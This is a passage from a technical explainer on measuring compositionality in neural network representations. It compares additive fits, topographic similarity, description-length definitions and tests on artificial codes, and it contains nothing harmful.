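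Topographic similarity can also be perfect when the additive fit is not, so neither score can replace the other. For example, we can add a third coordinate to the original vectors that is 0 for the red circle and the blue square and 0.9 for the other two objects. Objects that differ in one attribute are then about 1.35 apart and objects that differ in both are about 1.41 apart, so topographic similarity is exactly 1. But the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector cannot capture any of the variation in the new coordinate, so the additive fit explains only 71% of the total variance.

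### What additivity requires

An additive set of representations has only one possible decomposition if the part vectors are centred, meaning that those for each attribute sum to zero. Trager and colleagues prove this by averaging. The average over all objects must be the common vector u₀, and the average over the blue objects must be u₀ + u_blue. Averages like these determine every part vector.

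A centred vector still depends on which other values are in the data, so u_blue generally changes if we add green objects. The difference between the vectors for blue and red stays the same, which makes it safer to interpret than either vector alone.

Trager and colleagues also show that additive representations occupy few dimensions. If attribute i has nᵢ values, an additive set spans at most

1 + Σᵢ (nᵢ − 1)

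dimensions. Every representation is u₀ plus one centred vector for each attribute. The centred vectors of an attribute sum to zero, so the last one is minus the sum of the others and contributes no new direction. Five colours and four kinds of object give 20 phrases, whose vectors could span 20 dimensions in a large enough model. If the vectors are additive, they span at most 1 + 4 + 3 = 8.

Random vectors will almost never meet this condition exactly, but they will meet it in part. Twenty vectors have 19 independent differences, and the colour and object vectors can match 7 of them. An additive fit to random vectors therefore explains on average 7/19 of their variance, or 37%. For two colours and two shapes, the average is 2/3. An additive fit that explains 60% of the variance is thus well above chance for the 20 phrases but slightly below chance for the four objects.

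For models like CLIP, additivity also has a probabilistic meaning. CLIP measures how well a caption fits an image by the dot product of their vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Trager and colleagues treat this number as the logarithm of a probability, up to a constant. The vectors of captions that name a colour and a shape are then additive if and only if, according to the model, colour and shape are independent given any image. This means that once the image is known, learning that the caption says "blue" does not change the probability that it says "square".

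If a caption's vector is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, its dot product with the image vector is a colour term plus a shape term. The exponential of this sum is a colour factor times a shape factor, so colour and shape are independent. Conversely, if the probability is such a product for every image, its logarithm is a colour term plus a shape term. Since the theorem assumes that the image vectors span the whole space, each caption vector must then also be the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector.

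For example, the captions "red circle" and "blue square" both fit an image of a red circle beside a blue square, while "red square" and "blue circle" do not. Under independence, the product of the first two captions' probabilities must equal the product of the other two. A model that gives each correct caption a probability of nearly one half violates this condition, so its caption vectors cannot be additive. They must contain an interaction, whose dot product with the image vector is the logarithm of the ratio between the two products.

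Classifying images correctly requires less than independence. Trager and colleagues prove that if the best colour for an image is the same for every shape, and the best shape is the same for every colour, replacing the caption vectors with their additive approximations doesn't change the predicted caption. The ideal word for a colour comes from averaging over shapes, so if blue scores higher than red with every shape, it also scores higher on average. Additive approximations can therefore classify just as well as the original caption vectors even when the reconstruction error is substantial. But if, for image vectors in every possible direction, the whole ranking of colours is the same for every shape and the whole ranking of shapes is the same for every colour, the caption vectors must be exactly additive.

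### Why finer parts fit better

Adding attributes to a labelling never raises the least-squares error on the data used for the fit. Keeping the old part vectors and using a zero vector for each new attribute value reproduces the old fit, so the best new fit is at least as good. Splitting a part never raises the error either. If an evaluator divides blue into navy and sky blue, giving both the old vector for blue reproduces the old fit. In the extreme case, every input has its own part, and the error is zero whatever the representations are.

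Adding attributes usually improves the fit, even if they are meaningless. Guo and colleagues held out each combination in turn. If they had instead fitted all 90 of their averaged sentence vectors at once, 47 meaningless labels could have explained up to about half of the variance.

Suppose a model represents the red circle as 0, the red square as 0.2, and both blue objects as 1. We can fit these numbers using colour alone or using both colour and shape.

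| Labelling | Mean squared error, all four fitted | Mean squared error, each held out in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Colour and shape | 0.0025 | 0.04 |

Adding shape halves the error on the fitted data but doubles it on the held-out objects. The red objects differ by 0.2 and the blue objects do not differ at all, so a shape difference fitted to one colour is wrong for the other. Giving every input its own part would make it impossible to predict held-out inputs, because their parts would appear in no other input.

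### The same vectors with different labels

Two labellings with the same number of parts can lead to opposite conclusions about compositionality. The four objects from earlier can be labelled with a new attribute, match, which is 0 for the red circle and the blue square and 1 for the other two. The table also includes a second model, which represents each object by a single number.

| Object | Colour | Shape | Match | First model | Second model |
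|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | red | circle | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| red square | red | square | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| blue circle | blue | circle | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| blue square | blue | square | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |

Colour and match identify every object just as well as colour and shape do. For example, only the blue square is blue with a match of 0. But the scores are very different:

| | Colour and shape | Colour and match |
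|---|---|---|
| First model: variance explained by additive fit | 100% | 50% |
| First model: topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 |
| Second model: variance explained by additive fit | 0% | 100% |
| Second model: topographic similarity | −1 | 0.5 |

In the first model, the two objects with a match of 0 have the same average as the two with a match of 1, namely (0.5, 0.5), so the ideal words for match are zero. The fit therefore uses only colour, and recovers the first coordinate but none of the second. The test of additivity by differences also fails, because changing red to blue while keeping match the same adds (1, 1) if the match is 0 and (1, −1) if it is 1. Topographic similarity becomes negative because the red circle and the blue circle are close together but now differ in both attributes, while the red circle and the blue square are at opposite corners but differ only in colour.

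Apart from their average, four vectors can vary in three independent ways: by colour, by shape and by match. An additive fit to two of these attributes counts variation in the third as interaction. Variation by match is therefore pure interaction if we label the objects by colour and shape, but an ordinary part if we label them by colour and match. A four-entry table used as the composition function would give zero error for either labelling and so hide this difference.

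The second model is plausible, because a network trained only to separate red circles and blue squares from the other two objects could well represent match and nothing else. An additive fit of 0% would correctly show that colour and shape do not contribute separately to its representations, but those representations would still have a regular structure.

We can define shape in terms of colour and match just as easily as we defined match in terms of colour and shape. A red object is a circle if its match is 0 and a square if its match is 1, and for blue objects it is the other way round. Whether match or shape seems artificial depends on which one we learned first, so someone who had grown up with colour and match would find shape artificial.

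The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point in the 1950s with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Before that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue, yet the two words support conflicting predictions about emeralds examined later. We cannot reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. If "bleen" is the same word with green and blue exchanged, a speaker who starts from "grue" and "bleen" needs a date to define "green". Goodman concluded that we cannot choose words for predictions by the form of their definitions, and appealed instead to how often people had used the words successfully in the past.

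An evaluator can defend choosing colour and shape as the parts in much the same way. People have long found these words useful, and the researchers who made an artificial dataset may have generated its objects from colours and shapes. These are good reasons to ask whether a network's representations are built from colour and shape, but not evidence that they are.

### Choosing a labelling by held-out prediction

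We might use held-out prediction to decide which labelling is right. Suppose we leave out the blue square and fit the part vectors to the other three objects. For the first model, colour and shape predict (0, 1) + (1, 0) − (0, 0) = (1, 1), which is exactly right. Colour and match do worse, predicting (0, 0) + (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), which is a distance of 2 from the true vector.

The result is reversed for the second model. Colour and shape predict 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 for the blue square, whose true value is 0, while colour and match correctly predict 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

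Both tests used the same objects and the same two candidate labellings, and only the representations differed. Held-out prediction therefore identified the parts that suit each model's representations, not the right parts of the objects. An evaluator who keeps whichever labelling predicts best is inferring the parts from the representation, even if a person proposed all the candidates.

Choosing colour and shape in advance tests whether the representations are built from those two attributes, and they may not be. Searching for a labelling can also be sensible, but it tests whether the representations are regular under any labelling at all, and a long enough search may find one by luck. If we ignore the names of the values and the order of the attributes, there are only 3 ways to arrange four objects in a two-by-two table, but 5,040 ways to arrange nine in a three-by-three table and about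 18 billion ways to arrange sixteen in a four-by-four table.

If the evaluator uses held-out scores to choose among so many labellings, the chosen labelling's score is no longer a fair test, because the held-out objects helped to select it. A fair test needs further combinations that were not used in the search. The evaluator can also penalise a labelling for its complexity, as Elmoznino and colleagues do when they look for the parts that compress a representation best.

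## A definition that takes its parts from the representation itself

If different labellings suit different models, we could avoid choosing the labelling in advance. Elmoznino and colleagues object that scores built on parts chosen by the evaluator measure how well a representation fits those parts. A network that represents only "match" is perfectly regular, but it scores 0% on an additive fit to colour and shape.

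Elmoznino and colleagues also object to the usual composition functions. Trager and colleagues assume a sum, and Andreas assumes that parts combine along a tree, but a representation could follow another simple rule. Some researchers avoid such assumptions by training an unrestricted neural network to rebuild representations from parts, then testing it on new combinations. Elmoznino and colleagues regard success on this test as indirect evidence that the rule is simple, and propose measuring its simplicity directly, in bits.

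### Description length

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it exactly. The instruction "print 01 half a million times" is a short description of a string a million digits long. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x and stops. The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that takes y as input and prints x. It is close to zero when y is a copy of x, and about as large as K(x) when y has nothing to do with x.

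K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another by using an interpreter, whose length does not depend on x. A more serious problem is that no algorithm can calculate K(x) for every x. The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x), but in general we cannot rule out a shorter program.

Probabilities can be used to compress data. If sender and receiver agree on a probability distribution, the best code uses about −log₂ p bits for an outcome with probability p, which is one bit for a coin toss and three bits for a one-in-eight event. We can therefore describe a dataset in two steps, first specifying a distribution and then using it to encode the data. A more detailed distribution takes more bits to specify, but the data may then take fewer bits to encode. The best description minimises the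 total.

### Sentences, language, semantics and error

Let Z be a table with one representation in each row. Elmoznino and colleagues assume that the shortest program for printing Z first describes each row with a "sentence", meaning a sequence of discrete symbols, and then turns the sentences into vectors. The sentences are not in English or any other human language. They are whatever sequences compress the table best. The program has four components:

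- **The language**, p_w, is a probability distribution over sentences. Specifying it costs K(p_w) bits.
- **The sentences**, W, cost K(W | p_w) bits once we know the language. Sentences that are common in the language are cheap.
- **The semantics**, f, is the function that turns a sentence into a vector, and costs K(f) bits. (In earlier formulas, f stood for the model.)
- **The error**, K(Z | W, f), is the number of bits needed to correct the vectors that f produces. In practice f predicts a bell curve for each number in the vector, so an accurate and confident prediction needs few correction bits.

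The complexity of the representation is the smallest possible total:

K(Z) = min [K(p_w) + K(W | p_w) + K(f) + K(Z | W, f)]

where the minimum is over all languages, sentences and semantics. Compositionality is then the ratio

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W) = K(Z) / [K(f) + K(Z | W, f)]

The numerator measures how much the representation expresses, and the denominator measures how much we still have to specify once we have the sentences. The lowest possible value is 1. A high value means a short rule turns the sentences into a rich set of vectors. The semantics can be any function, but a complicated one takes more bits to describe.

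Consider 1,000 pictures that each show one of ten shapes in one of ten colours, with all 100 combinations equally likely. A network represents each picture by 20 numbers, which we round to 8 bits each. Four possible representations have the following costs, leaving out a few fixed instructions:

| Representation | Sentences (bits) | Semantics (bits) | Error (bits) | C(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour sets ten numbers, shape the other ten | 6,644 | 1,600 | 0 | 5.2 |
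| An unrelated vector for each combination | 6,644 | 16,000 | 0 | 1.4 |
| The same vector for every picture | 0 | 160 | 0 | 1 |
| Numbers spread evenly over their whole range | 0 | 0 | 160,000 | 1 |

In the first representation, the semantics stores ten short vectors for colours and ten for shapes and joins them end to end. In the second, it needs a lookup table of 100 full vectors. The gap grows with sentence length, because a lookup table needs an entry for every possible sentence, while the joining rule needs one only for every word. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) makes a similar argument by counting the ways to assign messages to objects. With our 100 objects and two-letter messages over ten letters, there are 100! ways to give every object its own message, so specifying one takes about 525 bits. If one position in the message must always name the colour and the other the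 shape, specifying an assignment takes about 45 bits.

A constant representation is easy to describe but expresses nothing, so the numerator is as small as the denominator. With a smooth continuum, the problem is the error. Words can record roughly where a vector lies, but each bit used for words removes at most one bit of correction, and most of the 160 bits per vector remain. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that a similar definition might work with continuous parts, though they consider only discrete ones.

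The values in the table also depend on choices that have little to do with the network. With 10,000 pictures instead of 1,000, the lookup table would score 5.2, because the sentences would take ten times as many bits while the lookup table would stay the same size. If we stored each number to 16 bits and the extra digits followed no pattern, the first representation's score would fall from 5.2 to 3.1. We can therefore compare two networks only on datasets of the same size and at the same precision.

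### Does compression determine the parts?

Elmoznino and colleagues describe W, p_w and f as intrinsic to the representation because the shortest program determines them. But minimizing the program's total length does not determine how its bits are divided among these components, and C(Z) depends on that division.

Suppose each sentence spells out all 160 binary digits of a vector. The semantics then only has to convert digits to numbers, which takes a short program for any representation. For the network with an unrelated vector for each combination, the language must now include a list of the 100 digit strings that occur, which takes 16,000 bits, and choosing one for each picture still takes 6,644 bits. The total is the same as before, apart from the fixed instructions. But the 16,000 bits have moved from the semantics to the language, so the denominator becomes very small and C(Z) becomes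 very large. C(Z) can be made very large for a smooth continuum in the same way, since the sentences can spell out all of its digits.

This resembles Zadrozny's construction, which made any language compositional by moving the difficulty into the meanings of the parts. We can prevent this by keeping sentences short or languages simple. In their lookup-table example, Elmoznino and colleagues assume exactly as many possible sentences as clusters of vectors, so the sentences cannot spell out digits. Their general definition includes a vocabulary and a maximum sentence length but no rule for choosing them.

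The encoding of the data matters too. Elmoznino and colleagues think worries about the choice of programming language are overblown, because that choice changes K(x) by at most a constant. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026), on the complexity of quantifiers such as "all" and "most", points out that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the encoding of the objects. Different ways of writing quantifiers as binary strings can change which of them count as simpler. The evaluator therefore still has choices to make when compression picks the parts, though fewer than when naming them by hand.

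### When the sentences are given

The same paper defines a second score for cases in which the sentences already exist:

Cᴸ(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | Wᴸ)

Here Wᴸ could be the captions that people write for pictures, the messages that artificial agents send each other, or the attributes from which researchers generated a dataset. Cᴸ is much easier to estimate than C(Z) because we only need to find the semantics. Cᴸ is still open to the objection about external parts, because Wᴸ comes from outside the representation. But it does not assume a sum or a tree, so it answers the objection to fixed composition functions.

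To estimate the denominator, Elmoznino and colleagues use prequential coding, which measures how quickly a neural network learns to predict the vectors from the sentences. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains the method as a transmission between two people, Alice and Bob. In our case both already have the sentences, and Alice wants to send Bob the vectors:

1. They agree on a network architecture, its initial weights and a training procedure.
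2. Alice sends the first few vectors with little or no compression.
3. Both train the same network on the vectors that Bob now has.
4. Alice uses the network's predictions to encode the next few vectors. Better predictions mean fewer bits.
5. They repeat the last two steps until Bob has every vector.

The total number of bits is the estimate of K(Z | Wᴸ). It includes the bits needed to describe the semantics, even though Alice never sends a network, because Bob can train the final network from the data he has received. Strictly speaking, they should retrain after every vector. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the usual shortcut of sending the data in blocks.

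Suppose Alice sends 50 vectors in five blocks of ten, and the number of bits she needs per vector falls from 100 in the first block to 60, 30, 20 and 20. The total is 2,300 bits. At the final rate of 20 bits per vector, she would have needed 1,000 bits, which is the estimate of the error. The other 1,300 bits were needed because the network was still learning, and they estimate the complexity of the semantics. If the vectors would take 5,000 bits without the sentences, Cᴸ is 5,000/2,300, or about 2.2. If the sentences didn't help the network at all, every vector would take 100 bits and Cᴸ would be 1.

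The true K(Z | Wᴸ) may be smaller than the estimate, because there may be a better way to send the vectors. A slow learner therefore makes a language look less compositional than it is. The ranking of languages could also change with the learner, though some evidence suggests that such rankings are stable. In *Cognitive Thermometers*, the order of quantifiers from easiest to hardest to learn was the same for LSTMs and transformers, which are quite different kinds of network.

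The numerator, K(Z), also needs an estimate. Elmoznino and colleagues could calculate it exactly for the communicating agents, whose objects were equally likely combinations of known attributes. For natural languages, they assumed K(Z) was the same for every language, so they could report only relative scores.

### Attempts to estimate C(Z)

Neither C(Z) nor Cᴸ can be computed exactly, because both are defined using Kolmogorov complexities, but researchers can still approximate Cᴸ. The greater practical difficulty with C(Z) is finding the sentences. In the 2024 paper, Elmoznino and colleagues calculated C(Z) only for artificial representations they had generated from known sentences and rules, and estimated only Cᴸ for trained systems.

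In an appendix, they sketch a way to estimate C(Z) for a trained network using a discrete autoencoder. One network would turn each vector into a sentence, another would learn the probabilities of the sentences, and a third would rebuild the vector. Training all three together would shorten the sentences and reduce the error. The loss function does not include the complexity of the language or of the semantics, so the method relies on neural networks' tendency to find simple solutions, or on extra penalties. Prequential coding would then measure both complexities. They warn that the most popular kind of discrete autoencoder is often unstable in training and can collapse into degenerate solutions.

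They also concede that the result might depend on the architecture, the training settings and the amount of data, and that methods with a linear composition function might be "inherently more stable" because they involve fewer choices. The concession matters because two laboratories that use the same labelling and the same least-squares fit get the same ideal words, whereas two discrete autoencoders could produce different sentences for the same vectors.

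According to the 2024 abstract, the paper's measure of compositionality can be "readily estimated using standard deep learning tools", but this is true only of the version with given sentences. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2025) dropped the claim from the abstract when they published the work at a machine-learning conference as *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality*. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate of C(Z) for a trained network.

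A less ambitious way to take parts from a model is to use a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each of a language model's internal vectors as a sum of a few of them. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested whether the features' effects on the model's behaviour also add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed various subsets, and measured the effect on tasks such as subject–verb agreement. They then fitted a sum of individual feature effects to the results for some subsets and tested it on others.

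For comparison, Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 contributions into 16 others that had the same total and spanned the same space. The learned features left less variation unexplained than the rotated ones in all 18 combinations of model and task. For agreement in the Mistral model, the median unexplained share was 2% with the learned features and 12% with the rotated ones. Parts that nobody named can therefore be better than arbitrary ones. But this test measures effects on behaviour, not how well the features rebuild the representation or how many bits they save.

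### What external parts are for

Even a perfect estimate of C(Z) would not show whether a representation is built from the parts someone is interested in. A hospital might want to know whether a diagnostic model represents a patient's age separately from the disease. C(Z) could be high even if the model's representation is built from parts that no doctor would recognise. To find out whether age is one of the parts, the hospital would have to compare the representation with the patients' recorded ages.

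From the beginning, Andreas asked whether the known structure of the inputs reappears in their representations. For that purpose, it is not a defect that a measure depends on the evaluator's vocabulary. Elmoznino and colleagues partly agree, since they describe their two scores as complementary and suggest using Cᴸ to test a representation against the known factors behind a dataset.

Their objection does apply when someone takes a poor score as evidence that a representation has no compositional structure. The score may be poor because the model uses other parts, the composition function is too restricted, or, as Guo and colleagues note, the list of concepts is incomplete or inaccurate. The objection is weaker against a good score on held-out combinations, because the parts predicted representations that the evaluator had not used to fit them.

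### Structure that appears when pieces are joined

In *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) cut an object into pieces and ask what new structure appears when they put the pieces back together. Their approach is different because it uses no sentences or semantics.

They explain the idea with computer programs. Suppose two pieces of code each contain the same ten lines once. Turning those lines into a reusable function would not shorten either piece by itself, but it would shorten the two together. The best library of functions for the whole program therefore contains something that neither piece's library does. The general definition replaces the library with a model, which is the part of a two-part description that captures patterns and leaves the remaining details to be listed separately. If several models give the same shortest total,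 the definition uses the simplest. For an object x made of pieces a and b, the amount of new structure is

K(mₓ | m_a, m_b)

which is the number of bits needed to specify the best model of the whole, given the best models of the pieces. It is close to zero if both pieces follow the same patterns, because the whole then needs no new model. It is also close to zero if the pieces are unrelated, because the two models can simply be placed side by side.

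Cutting the pieces repeatedly gives a tree, and the list of scores at all its joins is the object's structure profile. Random noise has low scores everywhere, whereas a piece of music would have new structure at many levels, as notes form motifs and motifs form phrases.

To test the definition, Elmoznino and colleagues searched for objects with high scores at every level. They began with strings of 128 symbols from an eight-letter alphabet and repeatedly halved them down to pieces of four symbols. The models were grammars, or lists of abbreviations such as A for "01" and B for "AA". An evolutionary search started from 10,000 random strings and ran for 2,000 generations. For comparison, a second search looked for strings with the longest possible grammars, whatever the grammars' form. The strings from the first search had fewer, shorter, and more deeply nested rules.

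For images of 64 by 64 pixels, the researchers cut each square into quarters and used small neural networks as the models. They measured new structure by how much the networks for the four quarters had to learn before they could reproduce the predictions of the network for the whole square. The search for new structure produced images with repeated motifs and shared colours, whereas a search for structure of any kind tended to produce bands of unrelated colours. The researchers admit it is hard to judge by eye whether the images contain real hierarchies. They ran this experiment only three times, compared with ten for the strings.

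In both experiments, the researchers fixed the cuts in advance, and the profile depends on the cuts. For example, take the string AABB, where A and B are long random sequences, and use grammars as models. If we cut the string in half, new structure appears inside each half, where A and B repeat, and none appears when we join the halves. If we instead build the string from left to right, the repetition of B appears only at the last join, so the top of the tree has a high score.

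Elmoznino and colleagues leave open which tree is right. They conjecture that it is the one with the largest total score, and prove that this tree has some attractive properties. For instance, each of its branches is also the best tree for its own piece. But for AABB, both trees have the same total score, the length of A plus the length of B, apart from small coding costs, so the conjecture does not clearly favour either.

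The choice of models also matters. For example, a string might consist of 1,000 random bits followed by an exact copy. A grammar has to store the repeated block as a rule, so joining the two halves creates about 1,000 bits of new structure. If the models can be any computable probability distributions, the simplest of the best models is "random bits followed by a copy", which takes only a few bits to specify, and the block itself counts as leftover detail. The researchers acknowledge that their practical scores depend on the coding method, but they have not tested how much the scores change with the method.

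This definition uses a different kind of part, a stretch of data such as half of a string or a quarter of an image, and it is not a way of estimating C(Z). Applied to a table of a network's vectors, it could show whether two groups of rows share a pattern that can't be found in either group alone. It could not treat colour and shape as parts, because they are not stretches of the table. Elmoznino and colleagues themselves conclude that any claim about how a whole is composed has to identify the whole's parts.

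## Tests on artificial data with known structure

One way to check a compositionality score is to build a code by a known rule and see whether the score is high when the rule is compositional and low when it is not. This requires deciding which rules count as compositional, and researchers have made different choices.

### Trivial and non-trivial composition

Korbak and colleagues call composition trivial when the meaning of a phrase is the overlap of the meanings of its words, and non-trivial when it needs a more complex rule. "Blue circle" is trivial because the blue circles are the things that are both blue and circles. "Biggest apple" is non-trivial because there is no set of biggest things to overlap with the apples, and the biggest apple may be smaller than most melons. "Good cook" is also non-trivial, because it doesn't mean a cook who is also a good person.

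They built nine codes for objects with a colour and a shape, usually with 25 colours and 25 shapes. One code was trivially compositional, they considered six non-trivially compositional, and two were controls that followed no rule.

| Code | How a message is formed |
|---|---|
| Trivial | One letter for the colour, then one for the shape, with no letter in both roles |
| Order-sensitive | The same, but "d" means blue in first position and square in second |
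| Negation | "x" means box and "!x" means circle, so a blue circle is "a!x" |
| Context-sensitive | The message names the colour, the shape or both, depending on what the listener needs |
| Rotated | Colours and shapes have numbers; one letter stands for their difference and the other for their sum |
| Entangled | The same, but the numbers wrap around like hours on a clock |
| Diagonal | One letter stands for the sum, and the other picks out one of the pairs with that sum |
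| Holistic (control) | Each object has its own randomly chosen pair of letters |
| Random (control) | Every letter is random, so two objects can share a message |

Korbak and colleagues scored the codes with TRE, topographic similarity, context independence, conflict count and the two disentanglement scores. They also trained a new network on 80% of the messages and measured how accurately it decoded the rest. Nearly all the measures were high for the trivial code and low for the controls. But the new network decoded five of the six non-trivial codes poorly, and most of the other measures were high only for the simplest of the six, such as negation and the order-sensitive code. Only TRE rated all six as compositional.

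For the paper's example messages, topographic similarity is 1 for the trivial, order-sensitive and negation codes, but only 0.10 for the diagonal code and −0.35 for the entangled and rotated codes. A random code would score about 0. In the rotated code, the two letters represent the sum and difference of the colour and shape numbers, so changing only the colour changes both letters. Raising both numbers by the same amount changes only the sum, and so only one letter. Objects that share a colour or a shape therefore always have messages that differ in both letters, while objects that share neither sometimes have messages that differ in only one. Positional disentanglement is 0 for the entangled, rotated and diagonal codes because each letter is equally informative about colour and shape.

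### What the success of TRE depends on

All seven measures start from the true colour and shape of each object, but only TRE also searches for the part vectors and matrices that best fit the messages. For the context-sensitive code, Korbak and colleagues also supplied the context as a part. Without it, no composition function could produce the three different messages for a blue square from "blue" and "square".

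The parts supplied for the negation code were only the colour and the shape, with none for "not". TRE handles "!x" as a two-character word for circle, so a low error does not show that TRE can detect negation. None of the nine codes contains a word like "biggest".

Addition is enough for the entangled, rotated and diagonal codes, although they look harder, because this version of TRE only requires the correct letter to get the highest total score. For example, suppose the correct letter is number a + b, where a is the colour's number and b is the shape's. If the colour gives letter k a score of 2ak − k² and the shape gives it 2bk, the total is highest at k = a + b.

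This works only if the sums do not wrap around. The example messages for the entangled code use ten letters for five colours and five shapes, so each sum has its own letter, and the code is the rotated code with different letters. Korbak and colleagues took the entangled code from *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, which used 31 letters for two attributes with 31 values each. In that original code, each value of an attribute occurs exactly once with each letter in a given position. Neither attribute alone gives any information about the letter, and adding their scores can do no better than guessing. TRE with addition would therefore rate the original code no higher than a random one, and the two-matrix function would not help.

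A more flexible composition function has the opposite problem. When Korbak and colleagues replaced addition with a small neural network, TRE was low even for the random and holistic codes, but high for the context-sensitive one. The network must have memorised the random messages, which a test on held-out combinations would have revealed.

Researchers also disagree about whether the entangled code should get a high score. Kharitonov and Baroni, who introduced it, call it non-compositional because a listener needs both letters to work out either attribute. By their standard, a low topographic similarity is therefore correct, although the other paper's standard makes it a mistake. The score also depends on the choice of parts. If we labelled the objects by sum and difference instead of colour and shape, the same messages would have a topographic similarity of 1.

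### Vectors built from artificial sentences

Elmoznino and colleagues tested C(Z), their ratio of description lengths, on vectors generated from random sentences. In the simplest experiments, a lookup table gave each word a short list of numbers, and they joined the lists for a sentence's words to form its vector. The standard setting had 1,000 sentences of 16 words, a vocabulary of ten words, and vectors of 64 numbers, four per word. They added a little noise, then varied one setting at a time.

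A second set of experiments used a grammar to arrange each sentence into a tree and combined the word vectors step by step, with a separate matrix for each grammatical rule. The grammar's width is the number of phrase types at each level of the tree, and its depth is the number of levels that have their own types.

| Setting increased | C(Z) | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | rises | falls |
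| Vocabulary size | rises sharply, then falls | falls |
| Length of the vectors | falls | rises |
| N-gram size | falls | falls |
| Grammar width | falls | follows only loosely, with much more noise |
| Grammar depth | falls | follows only loosely, with much more noise |

Elmoznino and colleagues argue that C(Z) moved in the intuitive direction every time. Longer sentences should make a representation more compositional, because a one-word sentence has no parts to combine. When the vector length is fixed, longer sentences also leave fewer numbers for each word, which shrinks the lookup table. Longer vectors have the opposite effect because they make each word more complex without adding new combinations.

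They expected compositionality to peak at an intermediate vocabulary size, because a very small vocabulary can express little and a very large one makes combining words less important. C(Z) did peak, and it peaked at a larger vocabulary size for longer sentences. Topographic similarity had no such peak, and the paper reports that it was highest with a one-word vocabulary, which can't express anything. But with one word and a fixed sentence length, all the sentences are identical, so topographic similarity, which is a correlation, is undefined. The appendix lists vocabularies of 2 to 100 words, so the highest value was probably at two.

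The n-gram size is the number of neighbouring words that share an entry in the lookup table. At a size of two, every pair of words has its own unrelated list of numbers, as if it were an idiom. The table grows from 40 numbers to 800, and to 160,000 at a size of four. Both scores fall, as they should if idioms make a language less compositional. A wider or deeper grammar needs more rules, and in the standard setting each rule's matrix has 200 numbers, as many as the vectors of 20 words.

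Topographic similarity varies because changing one word for another always counts the same in the distance between sentences, but the words' random vectors may be close together or far apart. Longer vectors even out these differences, while longer sentences make them worse. With only two words in the vocabulary, there is just one distance between different words, so the two sets of distances match closely.

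Whether C(Z) is right in these cases depends on what we want to measure. When sentence length, vocabulary or vector length varies, each word still contributes the same numbers wherever it appears in the sentence. An additive fit given the true words and their positions would be nearly perfect at every setting, so by Montague's condition compositionality does not change. Elmoznino and colleagues expected changes because their idea of compositionality includes how much a representation can express. They did not include TRE or an additive fit in the comparison and left such comparisons to future work.

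They also calculated C(Z) from the program that had generated the vectors, so these experiments don't test whether an evaluator could find the sentences. The definition requires the shortest program, which the generating program isn't always. At an n-gram size of four, the lookup table has 160,000 numbers, but the 1,000 vectors have only 64,000 in total, so listing the vectors would be shorter. The shortest program would probably still give a low score, but the calculation doesn't follow the definition exactly in this case.

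### Synonyms and free word order

Topographic similarity can also be below 1 for a perfectly regular code. Chaabouni and colleagues constructed three small languages for objects with two attributes. In one, the first two symbols together give the first attribute and the third symbol gives the second attribute. Its positional disentanglement is 1, but its topographic similarity is only 0.82, because a change in the first attribute sometimes alters one symbol and sometimes two. The other two languages have a topographic similarity of 0.75, although one relies more on the positions of symbols and the other on which symbols occur, with bag-of-symbols scores of 0.13 and 1 respectively.

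Conklin (2025) argues in *Information Structure in Mappings* that topographic similarity and positional disentanglement measure how regular a language is, and that a language can be compositional without being fully regular. Topographic similarity drops if a language has synonyms, because two messages about the same subject may then use different letters for it. It also drops if word order is free, because messages with the same letters in a different order can be far apart in edit distance. Natural languages have both synonyms and free word order. English has "loves" and "adores", and Basque allows several orders for "Ollie saw Ernest".

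Conklin therefore proposes measuring four kinds of variation separately. Each score runs from 0 for a perfectly regular language to 1 for a maximally variable one:

- **Synonymy** is high if many different letters can express the same part.
- **Homonymy** is high if the same letter can express many different parts, as "bank" does in English.
- **Word-order freedom** is high if a role, such as the subject, has no fixed position.
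- **Entanglement** is high if different roles share the same positions, as action and tense do in "went".

All four measures start from the probability of each letter in each position, given a part such as "Ollie as subject". For synonymy, Conklin calculates the entropy of the letters in each position and divides the lowest of these entropies by the largest possible entropy.

These scores do not fully separate the four kinds of variation. Suppose "a" and "b" always mean red and blue, "c" and "d" always mean circle and square, and speakers put the colour first half the time. There are no synonyms, but for a red object, each of the two letters is "a" half the time, "c" a quarter of the time and "d" a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 1.5 bits out of a possible 2. Synonymy is therefore 0.75, the same as word-order freedom, while entanglement is 1. A high synonymy score may be due entirely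 to free word order. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), a study of languages that emerge among people and language models, reports the synonymy, homonymy and word-order scores alongside topographic similarity, which helps when the scores disagree but does not remove this overlap.

Conklin compared languages that pairs of neural networks had developed to describe sentences such as "Ollie loves Osgood" with two artificial languages, one perfectly regular and one random. The regular language scored 0.62 on topographic similarity, although Conklin describes regular languages as scoring close to 1. The random language scored 0. The networks' languages averaged between 0.14 and 0.21, depending on network size, and their average variation was between 0.50 and 0.69. The networks still communicated about 97.5% of new sentences correctly, and 73% to 82% in a harder test with unfamiliar combinations.

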